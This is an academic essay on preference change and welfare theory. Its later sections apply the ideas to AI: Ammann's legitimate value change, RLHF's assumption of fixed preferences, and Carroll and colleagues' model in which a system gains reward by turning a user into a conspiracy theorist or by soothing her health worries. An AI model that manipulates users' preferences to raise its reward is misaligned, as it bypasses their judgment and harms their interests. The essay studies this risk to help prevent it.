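The operator of the procedure can choose Ines's career by choosing what to show her first, without lying to her. If a person's values have changed over the years, the operator can also choose which age to start from. A developer who picks one privileged reward function for an AI system to optimise has to make a similar choice.

The philosopher David Enoch doubts that anyone has a good reason to prefer one way of correcting preferences to another if preferences determine what is good. In an example that Sobel discusses, we have a reason to put fresh batteries in a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If the watch itself determined the time, it would always be right, and we would have no reason to improve it. Enoch therefore suspects that theorists idealise preferences to get answers they already accept on other grounds.

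Sobel replies that the corrections have their own purpose, which is to show a person what her options would really be like. If she wants something only because she has a false picture of it, then in a sense she doesn't want the thing as it is. He compares this with finding out which ice cream someone likes best. The testers can cleanse her palate between flavours and vary the order without knowing which flavour she will prefer.

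This seems a good answer to the charge of rigging, and it rules out an operator who leaves out the drownings. Varying the order helps with ice cream because her tastes stay the same while the aftertaste of the previous flavour changes, but in Ines's case it reveals two preferences, both based on an accurate picture of her options. An operator who tossed a coin to decide the order would no longer be steering her, but what is good for her would then depend on the toss.

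Yudkowsky tried to reduce the operator's power by having people's extrapolated wishes also govern how the extrapolation works. Someone still has to write the system's initial method for finding out what those wishes are.

### Sobel and Rosati on full information

Sobel wrote the 2009 paper to defend idealisation, but he had earlier raised one of the main objections to it. A fully informed person would need an accurate sense of every life open to her to compare them, and he couldn't see how anyone could have this. The blogger Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, sets out the argument as a series of alternatives. If the person only hears about the lives, she may miss things that can be learned only from experience. If she lives them in sequence and remembers them all, her memories distort the later ones. In Sobel's example, someone who has already had many kisses can't find out what another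 would have been like as a first kiss. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she will judge them at different times and from different points of view, and we need a further way to combine her judgments.

Rosati goes further and doubts that an adviser who fully appreciated very different lives could have a personality. In a review of Rosati's paper, Norlin (1995) gives the example of a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Appreciating either life requires being a certain sort of person. An adviser who could become both sorts would be so changeable that nothing in her character would lead her to prefer one life to the other.

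Several writers reply that the objections demand too much accuracy. Gwern argues that if a theory of the good had to be incapable of error, every serious ethical theory would fail. In a thesis Gwern discusses, Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives in pairs and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise, as we do when we compare flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa holds that someone can assess a life from facts about it, without taking the point of view of the person living it.

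Norlin suggests that "full information" could mean everything the person herself can know, which would avoid the need for an adviser who could not exist. This makes the procedure more coherent but easier to influence, because what a person can know depends partly on her upbringing and education. A school that never taught its pupils to listen to music might leave them unable to know what they had missed, and their informed preferences would then support the school's decision.

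Rosati also objects that even if the adviser is possible, her advice might not move the actual person. An adviser who understood how others feel would need a capacity for empathy, which the actual person may lack. That person might then be no more moved by the advice than someone who hates chocolate would be by the cravings of an imaginary self who loves it. In a related argument, Rosati says that a person's ideals may conflict with her current motivations. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers this by treating those ideals as part of her motivations. Sobel points out that we seldom feel alienated by advice merely because it goes beyond what we now want. For example, visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and parents tell children to try a food because they might like it.

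These replies are convincing when the adviser shares the person's basic concerns and just knows more, but less so when the adviser has acquired new basic concerns. Shemmer describes a fully informed self who goes through a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require, and who wants the actual person to convert too. The adviser's wishes aren't good for the actual person merely because they are the same person. If we require the adviser to be benevolent, we have to explain benevolence as concern for the person's well-being, which is what the theory was meant to define. Shemmer proposes instead that the adviser give only advice that the actual person could in principle reasonably accept. That protects her from an arbitrary conversion, but what she could reasonably accept depends on the person she already is.

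The objections also count against the obvious remedy for order dependence, which is to show Ines everything at once. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that people can value things as they do largely because of the limitations that full information removes. Someone who could feel the full force of the rescues and the drownings at once would differ from Ines in more than knowledge.

### Voorhoeve's argument step by step

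Voorhoeve directs his argument at Arneson's version and accepts its correction of preferences in full. Every preference in the argument is one that a person would have after ideal deliberation, so a defender can't reply that the preferences rest on ignorance or confusion.

1. A public standard of welfare should fit each person's own view of her good and stay neutral between reasonable views. Arneson's standard seems to do both, because he treats the good as "an empty basket" that people fill with their own considered evaluations.

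2. Everyone has a preference type, which consists of whatever determines how she would evaluate both her situation and her own preferences. Her limited preferences compare situations while her type stays fixed. Her extended preferences compare combinations of a situation and a type. For example, an artist may prefer being poor and loving art to being rich and loving finance.

3. People care about which type they are, and not only about which type is easiest to satisfy. Being committed to a friend or a cause includes wanting to stay committed. If someone didn't care at all what she valued, she would have no such commitments. A preference standard should therefore measure how far her extended preferences are satisfied.

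4. Extended preferences can change too, as when the artist becomes a contented banker without coercion or any damage to his ability to think.

5. Judging by his later preferences neglects his wish to remain an artist, judging by his earlier ones holds him to values he has given up, and compromises combine both faults.

6. No preference standard can therefore fully respect each person's view of her own good. Since that was the main advantage of Arneson's standard over a common list of goods, the case for preferring it is much weaker.

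Voorhoeve notes that Brandt, in the same book that introduced his test, also argued that changing preferences undermine a preference measure of welfare. Voorhoeve adds an account of which changes cause the problem. He imagines a woman who cares only about pleasure and whose favourite birthday dinner changes from fish to steak. Her limited preferences have changed, but her extended preferences still rank everything by pleasure, so we can use them to compare fish with a taste for fish and steak with a taste for steak. The problem arises only when her view of which preferences to have also changes.

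The third step is the easiest to resist. A defender could use only limited preferences and say that people's wishes about their own character belong to ethics rather than welfare. This would imply that the artist who ends up as a contented banker has lost nothing, and many artists would disagree. Extended preferences also bring complications. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) examines whether they can support comparisons between people, as Harsanyi hoped.

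### What a defender can answer

Fumagalli rejects as untenable the version of the theory based on ideal preferences, which require complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He defends informed preferences, which people can form using accurate information and considered judgment. These preferences need only be reasonably well informed and consistent, and the exact requirements can vary with the choice. This avoids most of what Sobel and Rosati found impossible about the ideal adviser.

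Weakening the conditions on idealised preferences doesn't avoid Voorhoeve's argument. The artist and the banker can both be accurately informed and have consistent preferences, so both can meet the weaker conditions as easily as the stronger ones. Fumagalli answers five objections, none of which concerns preference change, and he allows that further objections may arise.

Some of his replies do help. He discusses a rule from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, on which one option is unambiguously better than another if people never choose the second when the first is available. If their choices vary with circumstances that have no bearing on welfare, and they haven't made a demonstrable mistake, the rule leaves the two options unranked. Thoma also defends this approach. If we treat the artist's age as such a circumstance, neither career is unambiguously better, and the defender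 can accept that result. But the rule was designed for features of a choice that don't matter to welfare, like the position of cake in a cafeteria, and Voorhoeve asks whether a change in someone's values is also irrelevant to welfare.

Fumagalli also notes that economists can often set upper and lower limits on what something is worth to a person when her choices don't give a single figure. The woman's two informed orderings value a quiet evening at between half a meal and two meals, so the neighbour owes her between 2 and 8 meals. By either ordering, an offer of 9 is enough and an offer of 1 is too little. As long as we keep her original ordering in the range, further changes to her tastes can only widen the range. By influencing her, the neighbour could make a clear verdict uncertain, but he couldn't reverse it. This makes verdicts partly independent of influence, but leaves more cases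 without an answer.

Fumagalli's best general reply is that every theory of welfare faces contested cases. Voorhoeve's list of goods faces them too, such as how to weigh leisure against success. So Voorhoeve's argument does not show that economists should stop using informed preferences, which probably work well for many ordinary choices. The reply is weaker when we want to judge something that changes people's values, because the contested cases are then the ones we need to decide.

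### When all starting points converge

Idealisation would remove the problem if it led every starting person to the same result, but independence from influence requires somewhat less. The idealisation f has to give the same result only for the different people a process could turn p into. If the process could also affect the order of the corrections, the result has to be the same for every order. The results also need to agree only on the options we want to compare, so if those are bus routes, two starting people may go on disagreeing about music.

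The woman's quiet evenings can illustrate convergence. Let w be the number of meals that one quiet evening is worth to her, so that losing 4 evenings requires 4w meals in compensation. Her old tastes give w = 2 and her new ones w = 0.5, so the neighbour owes 8 meals by the old tastes and 2 by the new. Suppose each round of correction moves w halfway towards 1.2. The gap between the two values of w starts at 1.5 and halves every round, so after ten rounds it is about 0.0015. Both values are then very close to 1.2, and the neighbour owes about 4.8 meals whatever he has done to her tastes. But if the correction only removes factual mistakes, w does not change and the two debts remain 8 and 2 meals.

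Convergence therefore depends on whether something leads different people to the same value. Shared facts will do this when people disagree because of false beliefs, as they often do. Human nature may bring further agreement, since almost everyone has reason to avoid severe pain and wants some company. Campbell hopes that fully informed judges would come to agree even though their comparisons are rough. What people have in common makes it reasonable to expect them, once informed, to agree that health and friendship are good. It gives much less reason to expect them to agree on how much friendship to give up for a career, or how many meals a quiet evening is worth.

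Some philosophers expect rationality to produce agreement. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that claims about what we have reason to do presuppose that fully rational people would want the same things. Sobel argued against this convergence in a 1999 paper. Consistency alone doesn't produce it, since both of the woman's formulas rank every combination of evenings and meals without contradiction. Sobel defends the view that what is good for someone depends on attitudes that are neither true nor false and can differ between rational people. Anyone who accepts that view has little reason to expect all rational people to converge.

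We would have more reason to expect agreement if some things were worth wanting regardless of anyone's preferences. In Enoch's example, two watches that show different times will agree once a good repairer has set both to the correct time. Similarly, the artist and the banker might converge if ideal deliberation tracked an independent truth about value. But their preferences would then only be evidence of their good, not determine it. We would also have given up content neutrality, since a preference would count only if its object was worth having.

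Nobody can carry out the full idealisation procedure, so the evidence about whether idealised preferences would converge is indirect. Idealisation would probably produce agreement on some broad goods but leave lasting disagreement on many of the choices that divide earlier and later selves. Yudkowsky's proposal allows for this, since the system would act only where extrapolated wishes cohere, and he wanted it to be easier to block an action than to bring one about. When people disagreed, the system would leave things alone, so the existing state of affairs would become a baseline that their preferences hadn't selected.

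Agreement among the people alive at one time also doesn't show that people idealised from different starting points would agree. Suppose everyone in a city grew up with the same transport system and the same school lessons about it. Their informed preferences might agree completely, yet might have been different if the city had built another system. To find out, we would need to include the idealised preferences of people who grew up elsewhere, even though the city's residents already agree. Gwern thinks that objections to accounts like Brandt's may apply to Yudkowsky's proposal too. A commenter replies that the proposal uses hypothetical selves to choose an ethical theory, whereas Brandt's account uses them to measure how good a life is. That difference doesn't affect the point about starting points.

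## Tests for whether a preference change was legitimate

Idealising a person's preferences leaves in place much of the influence that shaped the person to begin with. We could instead examine that influence and judge by the latest preferences that arose legitimately, rather than look for an authoritative time or ideal. Suppose a mother argues her son out of his contempt for foreigners, and a cult later drugs him into devotion to its leader. Both changed what he wants, but we could count the preferences he had after the argument and disregard the ones he got from the cult.

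This rule weakens the demand for independence from influence, because it lets the process we are judging change the verdict by legitimately changing what people want. A casino could take credit for pleasing the customers it won over if it described its games honestly, but not if it hid the odds. We also have to decide which preferences replace the ones we disregard, as in the music club case.

Philosophers have proposed testing a preference by its history, by whether the person approves of it, and by the methods other people used to instil it. These tests overlap, and applying them all to the same cases is the easiest way to see how they differ.

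### Leah, Owen and Clara

Leah is nine and bored by music. Her teacher makes the class sing every morning, plays recordings she herself loves, and tells Leah that she has a rare gift, which isn't true. At sixteen Leah sings for pleasure most days and is grateful to the teacher.

Owen had no interest in a cola until he saw months of adverts in which attractive friends drink it on a beach. Now he craves one every afternoon. He attributes the craving to the flavour and is pleased to have found a drink he likes.

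Clara wanted to be a doctor, but her country bars women from medical school. By thirty she finds medicine unappealing and prefers running a household. Nobody argued with her about it or lied to her, and she says she is content.

### How the preference arose

The best-known argument for looking at a preference's history is in Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If only satisfied wants matter, the fox loses nothing when someone keeps the grapes from him. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his preference is a poor justification for keeping them from him. The same problem arises if Clara's government defends the ban by pointing out that women like her don't want to study medicine.

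Elster calls such preferences adaptive, in a narrower sense than von Weizsäcker's. He doesn't object to what he calls character planning, in which a person recognises what she can't have and deliberately reshapes her wants to fit. But it is hard to say why this is better than what the fox does. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three answers in Elster's book and rejects them all. Elster calls the fox's change purely causal, but presumably character planning has causes too. He says that the change happens behind the fox's back, but so does getting hungry, which doesn't threaten anyone's autonomy. And he says that drives shape the fox's preferences while meta-preferences shape the planner's, but a meta-preference can itself be sour grapes.

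Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, looks at the result instead, and argues that only character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences. Clara may still admire doctors and envy her brother's medical career, which fits badly with her professed indifference. But she could pass this test by adapting more thoroughly, until she no longer admired doctors.

Colburn's own answer is that the fox is subject to covert influence. An influence is covert if it explains a preference only as long as the person doesn't know about it. The fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he sees that he believes it only because they are out of reach. The cause of hunger isn't covert, because someone who learns what it is stays hungry for the same reason. Colburn also uses an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during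 a film. Viewers may still want ice cream after they find out, but then they either have their own reasons for wanting it or experience the desire as an unwelcome craving, so the hidden frames no longer fully explain it.

Owen's craving fails this test if it depends on a link between cola and friendship that he would find ridiculous once somebody spelled it out. Leah mostly passes. She knows about the morning singing and can accept it as the reason she loves music, although any part of her love that depends on believing in her gift would fail. Clara fails if she explains her preference by the faults of a medical career, but passes if she says she couldn't become a doctor and chose to stop wanting to be one, even though the ban is the same in both cases. Colburn notes David Zimmerman's related worry that Elster cannot separate character planning from self-abnegation, in which someone consciously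 gets rid of desires because her options are so restricted.

John Christman's historical test relies on how the person would react to the process. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions, which are roughly these:

- She didn't resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it.
- Her lack of resistance wasn't due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
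- Her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Critics usually object that hardly anyone's upbringing would pass such a test. Children acquire a language, a diet and a set of loyalties before they can reflect on any of them. Leah did pay attention to the singing, but she groaned about it every morning, so her love of music seems to fail the first condition. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, starts from the fact that nobody is self-made, so he does not require a history without influence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of autonomy likewise think that self-determination is compatible with social ties. But the conditions may still be too strict. *Autonomy and History* argues that many autonomous desires lack proper origins. It objects similarly to Mikhail Valdman's alternative, which ignores origins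 but requires the person to have decided, after deliberation, that a desire is worth keeping and acting on.

A defender could reply that Leah wouldn't have resisted if she had understood what the singing would do for her. This is plausible, but someone who understands that already appreciates music in a way the nine-year-old didn't. We still have to decide whether the bored child's resistance counts or the later music lover's, which is again a choice between earlier and later selves.

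Gradual changes raise the same difficulty. Suppose Owen's liking for cola is measured from 0 to 10, and he would resist any influence he expected to move him more than 2 points. He would resist a campaign that took him from 0 to 8 if he considered all of it at the start, but he would accept each of its four monthly steps of 2 points if he considered them one at a time. Christman's first condition, as Mele quotes it, is compatible with either way of attending to the process.

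### Whether the person approves

The endorsement test is simpler, since a preference passes if the person approves of having it. The test draws on work by Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, who both explained autonomy through people's attitudes to their own desires. Dworkin described autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's preferences and to accept or try to change them in the light of higher-order preferences and values. Leah, Owen and Clara all approve of what they now want, so their preferences pass. If Owen came to wish he could get through an afternoon without cola, his craving would fail.

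Donald Bruckner argues on similar grounds that many of the adaptive preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are rational and worth pursuing. Our preferences are sensitive to past choices in general, and this supports a presumption that adaptive ones are rational too. He uses the person's own appraisal to decide which preferences are worth pursuing, though he doesn't give second-order preferences a special role in instrumental rationality. Someone who was never good enough to play professional football may come to love coaching children. If he reflects and still thinks coaching is a fine thing to do, it would be strange to call his love of it defective because he couldn't have been a player.

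Clara, who aims very low to avoid frustration, is a harder case. One objection is that such a person wastes her talents, whatever she thinks of the result. Bruckner resists this objection, and accepting it would mean giving up content neutrality. But he admits that not just any reflection is enough, and that requiring full information about the alternatives would be too demanding.

Elster and Bruckner may disagree less than they seem to, because Bruckner is discussing what it is rational for a person to pursue and Elster what can justify a social arrangement. Clara may have good reason to run her household well and enjoy it, and no reason to spend her life regretting that she couldn't pursue medicine, but that doesn't show that the ban did her no harm. So a preference standard that measures the ban's effects needs more than her approval, even if her approval is enough to guide her own choices.

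Approval can also come from the influence we are judging. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing has taught her to want to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such disobedient desires. The endorsement test implies that her reluctance should give way, but Friedman thinks she may be more autonomous if she acts on it. If her upbringing instilled the wish to be obedient, that wish seems to have no more authority than her reluctance.

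We could require her to approve of the wish as well. But her upbringing might have instilled that approval too, so we would need her to approve of it in turn, and so on without end. If we stop at some level, we rely on an approval that hasn't passed the test.

Frankfurt replied that a decisive commitment ends the regress, because the person sees no need to enquire further. But a thoroughly indoctrinated person might be just as decisive. Friedman proposed that no level should have special authority, and that a person is autonomous when her desires, standards and principles fit together. Christman answers that severe enough conditioning can produce a coherent set of desires, and even a coherent life. Quante explains in *Autonomous by default* (2012) that Christman began from Frankfurt's and Dworkin's theories and added history largely to address the problems in Frankfurt's. Dworkin added a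 requirement of "procedural independence", which excludes influences such as hypnosis that subvert a person's capacity to reflect. This requirement stops the regress, but only by adding a test of the preference's history or the means of influence.

We could instead test whether the person would have approved of the change in advance, since the change can't have produced that approval. At eighteen Clara would have been appalled to learn what she would later want, so her change would fail. Unfortunately, Leah's would fail too, because at nine she wanted to be outside playing.

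### The means people used

Under the third test, a preference change is legitimate if other people brought it about with reasons and evidence, and illegitimate if they used deception or pressure or bypassed the person's judgment. Philosophers call most of these illegitimate methods manipulation, but they disagree about how to define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes three main types of account. The first defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or undermines reason, for example by staying hidden, but nagging and guilt trips are easy to notice and most people would still call them manipulative. The second treats manipulation as trickery, which leaves out peer pressure that involves no deception. The third treats it as pressure short of coercion, which leaves out simple misdirection. Some philosophers count influence as manipulation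 if it fits either of the last two accounts. Others, such as Felicia Ackerman, deny that manipulation can be defined by necessary and sufficient conditions.

A standard doesn't need a full definition of legitimacy if it names the features that count against a change. Owen's adverts fail because they work through an association and give him no reason to prefer the cola. Adverts that truthfully told him how much caffeine it contains would probably pass, although an advertiser could still mislead him by choosing which facts to mention. The false praise in Leah's case is a trick, and perhaps the teacher should have managed without it. The morning singing is harder to classify because it is neither an argument nor a deception. Leah couldn't have weighed the reasons for loving music before she had learned to hear it properly.

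In Clara's case there may be nothing for the test to apply to, because the government closed an option and made no attempt to change her mind. We can call the ban unjust, but then we are relying on a theory of justice. Some theories of autonomy do cover her case. Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, describes "constitutively relational" accounts, on which a person's social standing is part of her autonomy. On such an account, the ban can make Clara less autonomous however she came by her preference. But this assesses her position in society rather than how her preference arose.

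| Case | History | Endorsement | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leah comes to love music | Passes Colburn's test, apart from the praise; doubtful on Christman's | Passes now, would have failed at nine | Passes, apart from the praise |
| Owen comes to crave cola | Fails if the adverts work covertly | Passes while he is glad of it | Fails |
| Clara stops wanting to be a doctor | Fails unless she adapted knowingly | Passes now, would have failed at eighteen | Nothing to assess |

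Using the means test requires a view of good reasoning. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs don't seem manipulative, even when they tell a smoker nothing new about the risks. A natural explanation is that fear is an appropriate response to lung disease, but this requires some idea of how much fear smoking deserves. Similarly, we may accept the teacher's infectious enthusiasm because we think music merits enthusiasm, and object to the beach party because we think a cola doesn't. We would then be judging the means partly by the value of what each person came to want.

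Claudia Mills avoids part of this problem by defining manipulation by the influencer's own standards. On her account, manipulators present reasons they know are bad as good ones. The test therefore doesn't depend on our opinion of music or cola, but it also means that a cult leader who believes what he says isn't manipulating anyone. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, which would count the cult leader as a manipulator but requires deciding which reasons are objectively good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these could be moral, prudential or of several other kinds.

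A more modest reply is a short list of forbidden means, such as lying, hiding the odds, threatening people and wearing them down when they are tired. People who disagree about what is worth wanting can mostly agree that they don't want to be treated in these ways. The list doesn't classify borderline methods. A surgeon has to describe an operation as having a 90 per cent survival rate or a 10 per cent death rate, or mention one figure first, and some evidence suggests that more patients agree when they hear about survival. Some influence is unavoidable, but that doesn't make every use of it acceptable, and it doesn't excuse deliberate harm.

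The tests can also conflict when someone asks for the influence. Suppose a man who hates running hires a hypnotist to make him love it. He approves beforehand and afterwards, but the method bypasses his judgment. Colburn discusses a similar case and treats the decision to use the technique as the important part, so he can count the change as character planning even if the technique is covert. The change would fail a test of the means alone.

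### Using the tests on AI systems

Nora Ammann, who writes about AI safety, calls this the problem of legitimate value change. She argues from three premises: people's values are malleable, some ways of changing them are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems can affect how they change. She concludes that AI systems could do harm both by causing illegitimate changes and by obstructing legitimate ones. An assistant that kept its user's values exactly as they were would not cause illegitimate changes, but it could still obstruct legitimate ones.

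Ammann judges legitimacy by how a preference changes, regardless of what the person ends up valuing. In each of her examples, someone comes to love jazz. One man suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively. A woman joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. A third person watches video after video about jazz because a recommendation system keeps suggesting them. Ammann considers the first change legitimate and the second illegitimate, and proposes that the difference is how far people direct the process themselves and can slow, stop or redirect it. The third case is mixed by this criterion because the viewer could have stopped, but he never set out to love jazz, and the platform may have weakened his ability to reflect on what he was doing.

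Ammann presents this as a partial account and wants to test it on parenting and education, which it does have difficulty with. Leah couldn't leave the singing class, though she could have stopped singing once she left the school. One commenter objected that some changes, like crossing a rope bridge, can't safely be stopped halfway, even though a person might approve of them before, after, and on full reflection. Ammann grants that her criterion would exclude some changes that are good from several points of view, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful. She accepts this because she thinks giving up on legitimacy risks something much worse, and because she isn't sure that a person has a single idealised self whose approval could settle the matter.

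The formal models AI researchers use don't distinguish legitimate preference changes from illegitimate ones. Carroll and colleagues describe a system that turns a man into a conspiracy theorist, then point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. The structure includes which preferences he would have and how he would rate each action, but not whether lies or evidence changed his preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise concludes that without further norms it is unclear which of a person's changing preferences a system should follow.

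*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in real conversations, includes such norms in its instructions for labelling cases of "value judgment distortion". Helping a user articulate values she already held doesn't count as distortion, and neither does correcting a factual mistake, even if her values then change. Conversations in which the user keeps a critical distance or reaches her own conclusions are also excluded. Whoever applies the instructions has to separate "genuine learning" from "inappropriate adoption", which is the judgment the philosophical tests were supposed to explain. The instructions also require the distortion to come from the system's influence within a single conversation, so they could miss a change spread over a hundred conversations. User regret is useful evidence, but someone who has completely absorbed the new values won't express any.

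*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a limit that a computer could check more easily. It compares how a person's preferences develop under the system with how they would develop under a baseline policy. The total divergence must stay within a budget B, and no single step may exceed a maximum δ. If δ is 0.2, an honest argument that moves someone by 0.3 breaks the rule but a lie that moves her by 0.1 doesn't, because the rule limits the size and speed of a change regardless of how it was brought about. The result also depends heavily on the baseline, which the paper suggests might be a human tutor in education. If the human tutor flattered pupils as Leah's teacher did, an AI tutor that flattered them equally would show no divergence.

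*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes stricter safeguards the more power a system has over people's preferences. These include reflective endorsement, disclosure, ways to contest and reverse the influence, and measures of well-being that don't depend on the preferences in question. Combining safeguards makes sense because each test misses some cases. If Owen's adverts work covertly, disclosure would stop them from working, but it wouldn't help Clara, who knows all about the ban.

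Users also have views about the process. In the survey behind *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 per cent of respondents opposed AI that actively advances a position and tries to influence them. Many wanted to make their own decisions, and many wanted the system to be impartial. But some objected to a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and others to a "woke/liberal" one, so a system that seemed unbiased to one group could seem biased to the other.

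### Neutral about content, partial about process

We can check whether a test is neutral about content by swapping what the people in our examples prefer. Suppose Leah's teacher had taught her to love cola, and months of adverts had given Owen a craving for choral music. If nothing else in the two stories changes, Colburn's test, Christman's test, the endorsement test and the short list of forbidden means all give the same results as before. Only the fuller version of the means test gives different results, because it depends on whether music or cola merits the enthusiasm.

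None of the tests is neutral about how preferences should form, which people also disagree about. A monk may believe that obedience is the right way to form his desires and that private reflection corrupts them. Christman can partly accommodate him. He argues that for any process we might say undermines autonomy, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices formed that way, and he would count those choices as autonomous. This covers a monk who joined the order after thinking it over, but not one who grew up there under a discipline that kept him from ever considering whether to leave.

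A liberal state has a reason to take sides here. Christman's *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* explains that, in the Enlightenment tradition, political power is legitimate only if citizens can freely support it, which assumes that they can critically appraise their own values. The argument won't persuade the monk, who rejects the ideal behind it.

Favouring a process also affects which preferences survive. Children who learn to question what adults tell them will probably keep a love of chess more often than a love of unquestioning obedience, even if nobody criticises obedience. Even if an AI system designed to encourage reflection doesn't score preferences by their content, its users' preferences may gradually diverge from those of people whose systems encourage deference to tradition. A test that assumes the value of reflection can't show that the first group's preferences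 are better.

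## Learning from human feedback that the system can influence

A system trained on human feedback doesn't check how people formed their preferences unless its designers add such a check. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. If training rewarded the assistant for her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice eats badly and is truly satisfied, though the Alice who gave the first instruction might be horrified. Her later preferences have become the reference point, perhaps without anyone at the company deciding that they should.

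### Where training assumes fixed preferences

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Nobody can write down a formula for a good conversation, so developers estimate one from people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they usually take these steps:

1. The system produces two answers to the same request, and a human rater picks the better one.
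2. From many such comparisons, developers fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score. In the usual formula, if answer A scores d points more than answer B, raters pick A with probability 1/(1 + e^−d). A lead of 1 point means that they pick A about 73 per cent of the time.
3. Training adjusts the system until its answers score highly on the reward model.

Step 2 assumes that preferences are fixed, because the reward model gives each answer one score regardless of who judged it or when. Suppose Alice always picks salad over burgers in January and burgers over salad in June. If the developers pool equal numbers of her choices from each month, each food wins half the time and the two get the same score, although Alice was never indifferent. Adding the date to the data would separate the two months, but the developers would then have to decide which month's scores to use. Step 3 also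 relies on this assumption, because training treats the scores as a fixed target even though the system's answers may change how people judge the next ones.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can, in practice, correct the feedback until it reveals one true set of preferences, because this would take an accurate model of every human bias. For example, a bad chess player's moves look much like those of someone trying to lose, so we can't infer what he wants without assuming something about how well he plays.

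### A model in which the reward function changes

Researchers usually describe such training with a Markov decision process, which has states, actions, a rule for what happens next and a single reward function. The Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) of Carroll and colleagues allows for many reward functions. It consists of ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of states the world can be in.
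- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in.
- A is the set of actions the AI system can take.
- T gives the probability of each next world state and next cognitive state, given the present ones and the system's action.
- R_θ is a family of reward functions, one for each θ in Θ. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the value that a person in cognitive state θ places on action a when it leads from s to s′.

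Under the rule T, the system's actions can change the person. With the family R_θ, we can ask how a person in one cognitive state would judge what happens to her in another, much as a sober man can say what his friends should do when he is drunk.

A person's cognitive state includes anything that affects her judgements, such as her beliefs and moods. If a man turns down breakfast because he has just eaten, a crude learning method may record a new reward function. So a change in the reward function is not always a preference change in the strict sense.

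The conspiracy example has one world state and two cognitive states for Bob, natural and influenced. At each step the system either shows Bob conspiracy theories, which puts or keeps him in the influenced state, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural state.

| Bob's cognitive state | Value of doing nothing | Value of showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

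A policy, or rule for choosing actions, is optimal with respect to a cognitive state θ if no other policy has a higher expected total reward when R_θ is used to score every step. The optimal policy with respect to the natural Bob is never to show him the theories, even if he becomes a believer, while the optimal policy with respect to the influenced Bob is to show them at every step. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if, as in Bob's case, no policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach.

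We still have to choose a reference point if, instead of using a new model, we include Bob's cognitive state in the state of the world and use one reward function that depends on it. The obvious way to do this is to score each step by his cognitive state at that step, which makes that state the reference point. Carroll and colleagues prove that any objective defined over whole histories can be rewritten as an ordinary decision process, as long as each state records everything that has happened so far. This makes an objective easier to work with once we have chosen it, but it gives us no reason to choose one over another.

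One definition of influence compares a policy with one that always does nothing. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over sequences of the person's cognitive states that would result from doing nothing. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution, and an objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person.

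By this definition, stopping someone from changing her mind is influence, and so are side effects. Suppose an objective rewards a system only for acting at random, and random behaviour happens to unsettle people. Every optimal policy then influences them, so there is an influence incentive even though the objective doesn't mention people. But if two policies tie for best and only one of them leaves the person alone, there is no influence incentive, although training might still produce the policy that influences her.

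### Whose evaluation counts

An objective for a DR-MDP has to specify which cognitive state to use when scoring each step. Suppose there are H steps, numbered from 0 to H − 1. Let θ(t) be the person's cognitive state at step t, and let r(t, θ) be the value that someone in state θ places on what happens at step t. The table gives five objectives and the scores each assigns to two policies over three steps, when Bob starts in his natural state. In general, the system maximises the expected value of the formula.

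| Objective | Formula | Always show theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r(t, θ(t)) | 100 | 30 |
| Final reward | Σ r(t, θ(H)) | 300 | 30 |
| Initial reward | Σ r(t, θ(0)) | −300 | 30 |
| Myopic reward | r(t, θ(t)), for the current step only | −100 at the first step | 10 at the first step |
| Privileged reward, with the natural Bob as θ* | Σ r(t, θ*) | −300 | 30 |
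| Privileged reward, with the influenced Bob as θ* | Σ r(t, θ*) | 300 | −300 |

**Real-time reward** scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. Carroll and colleagues match it to recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning, which count clicks and other engagement as they happen, and to TAMER, a method in which a human trainer scores a system's behaviour while watching it.

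The natural Bob scores his first exposure to the theories at −100, and the influenced Bob scores each later one at 100. After one step, the total is −100 for showing him theories and 10 for doing nothing. The totals are 0 and 20 after two steps, and 100 and 30 after three, so influencing Bob gives the higher total from the third step on.

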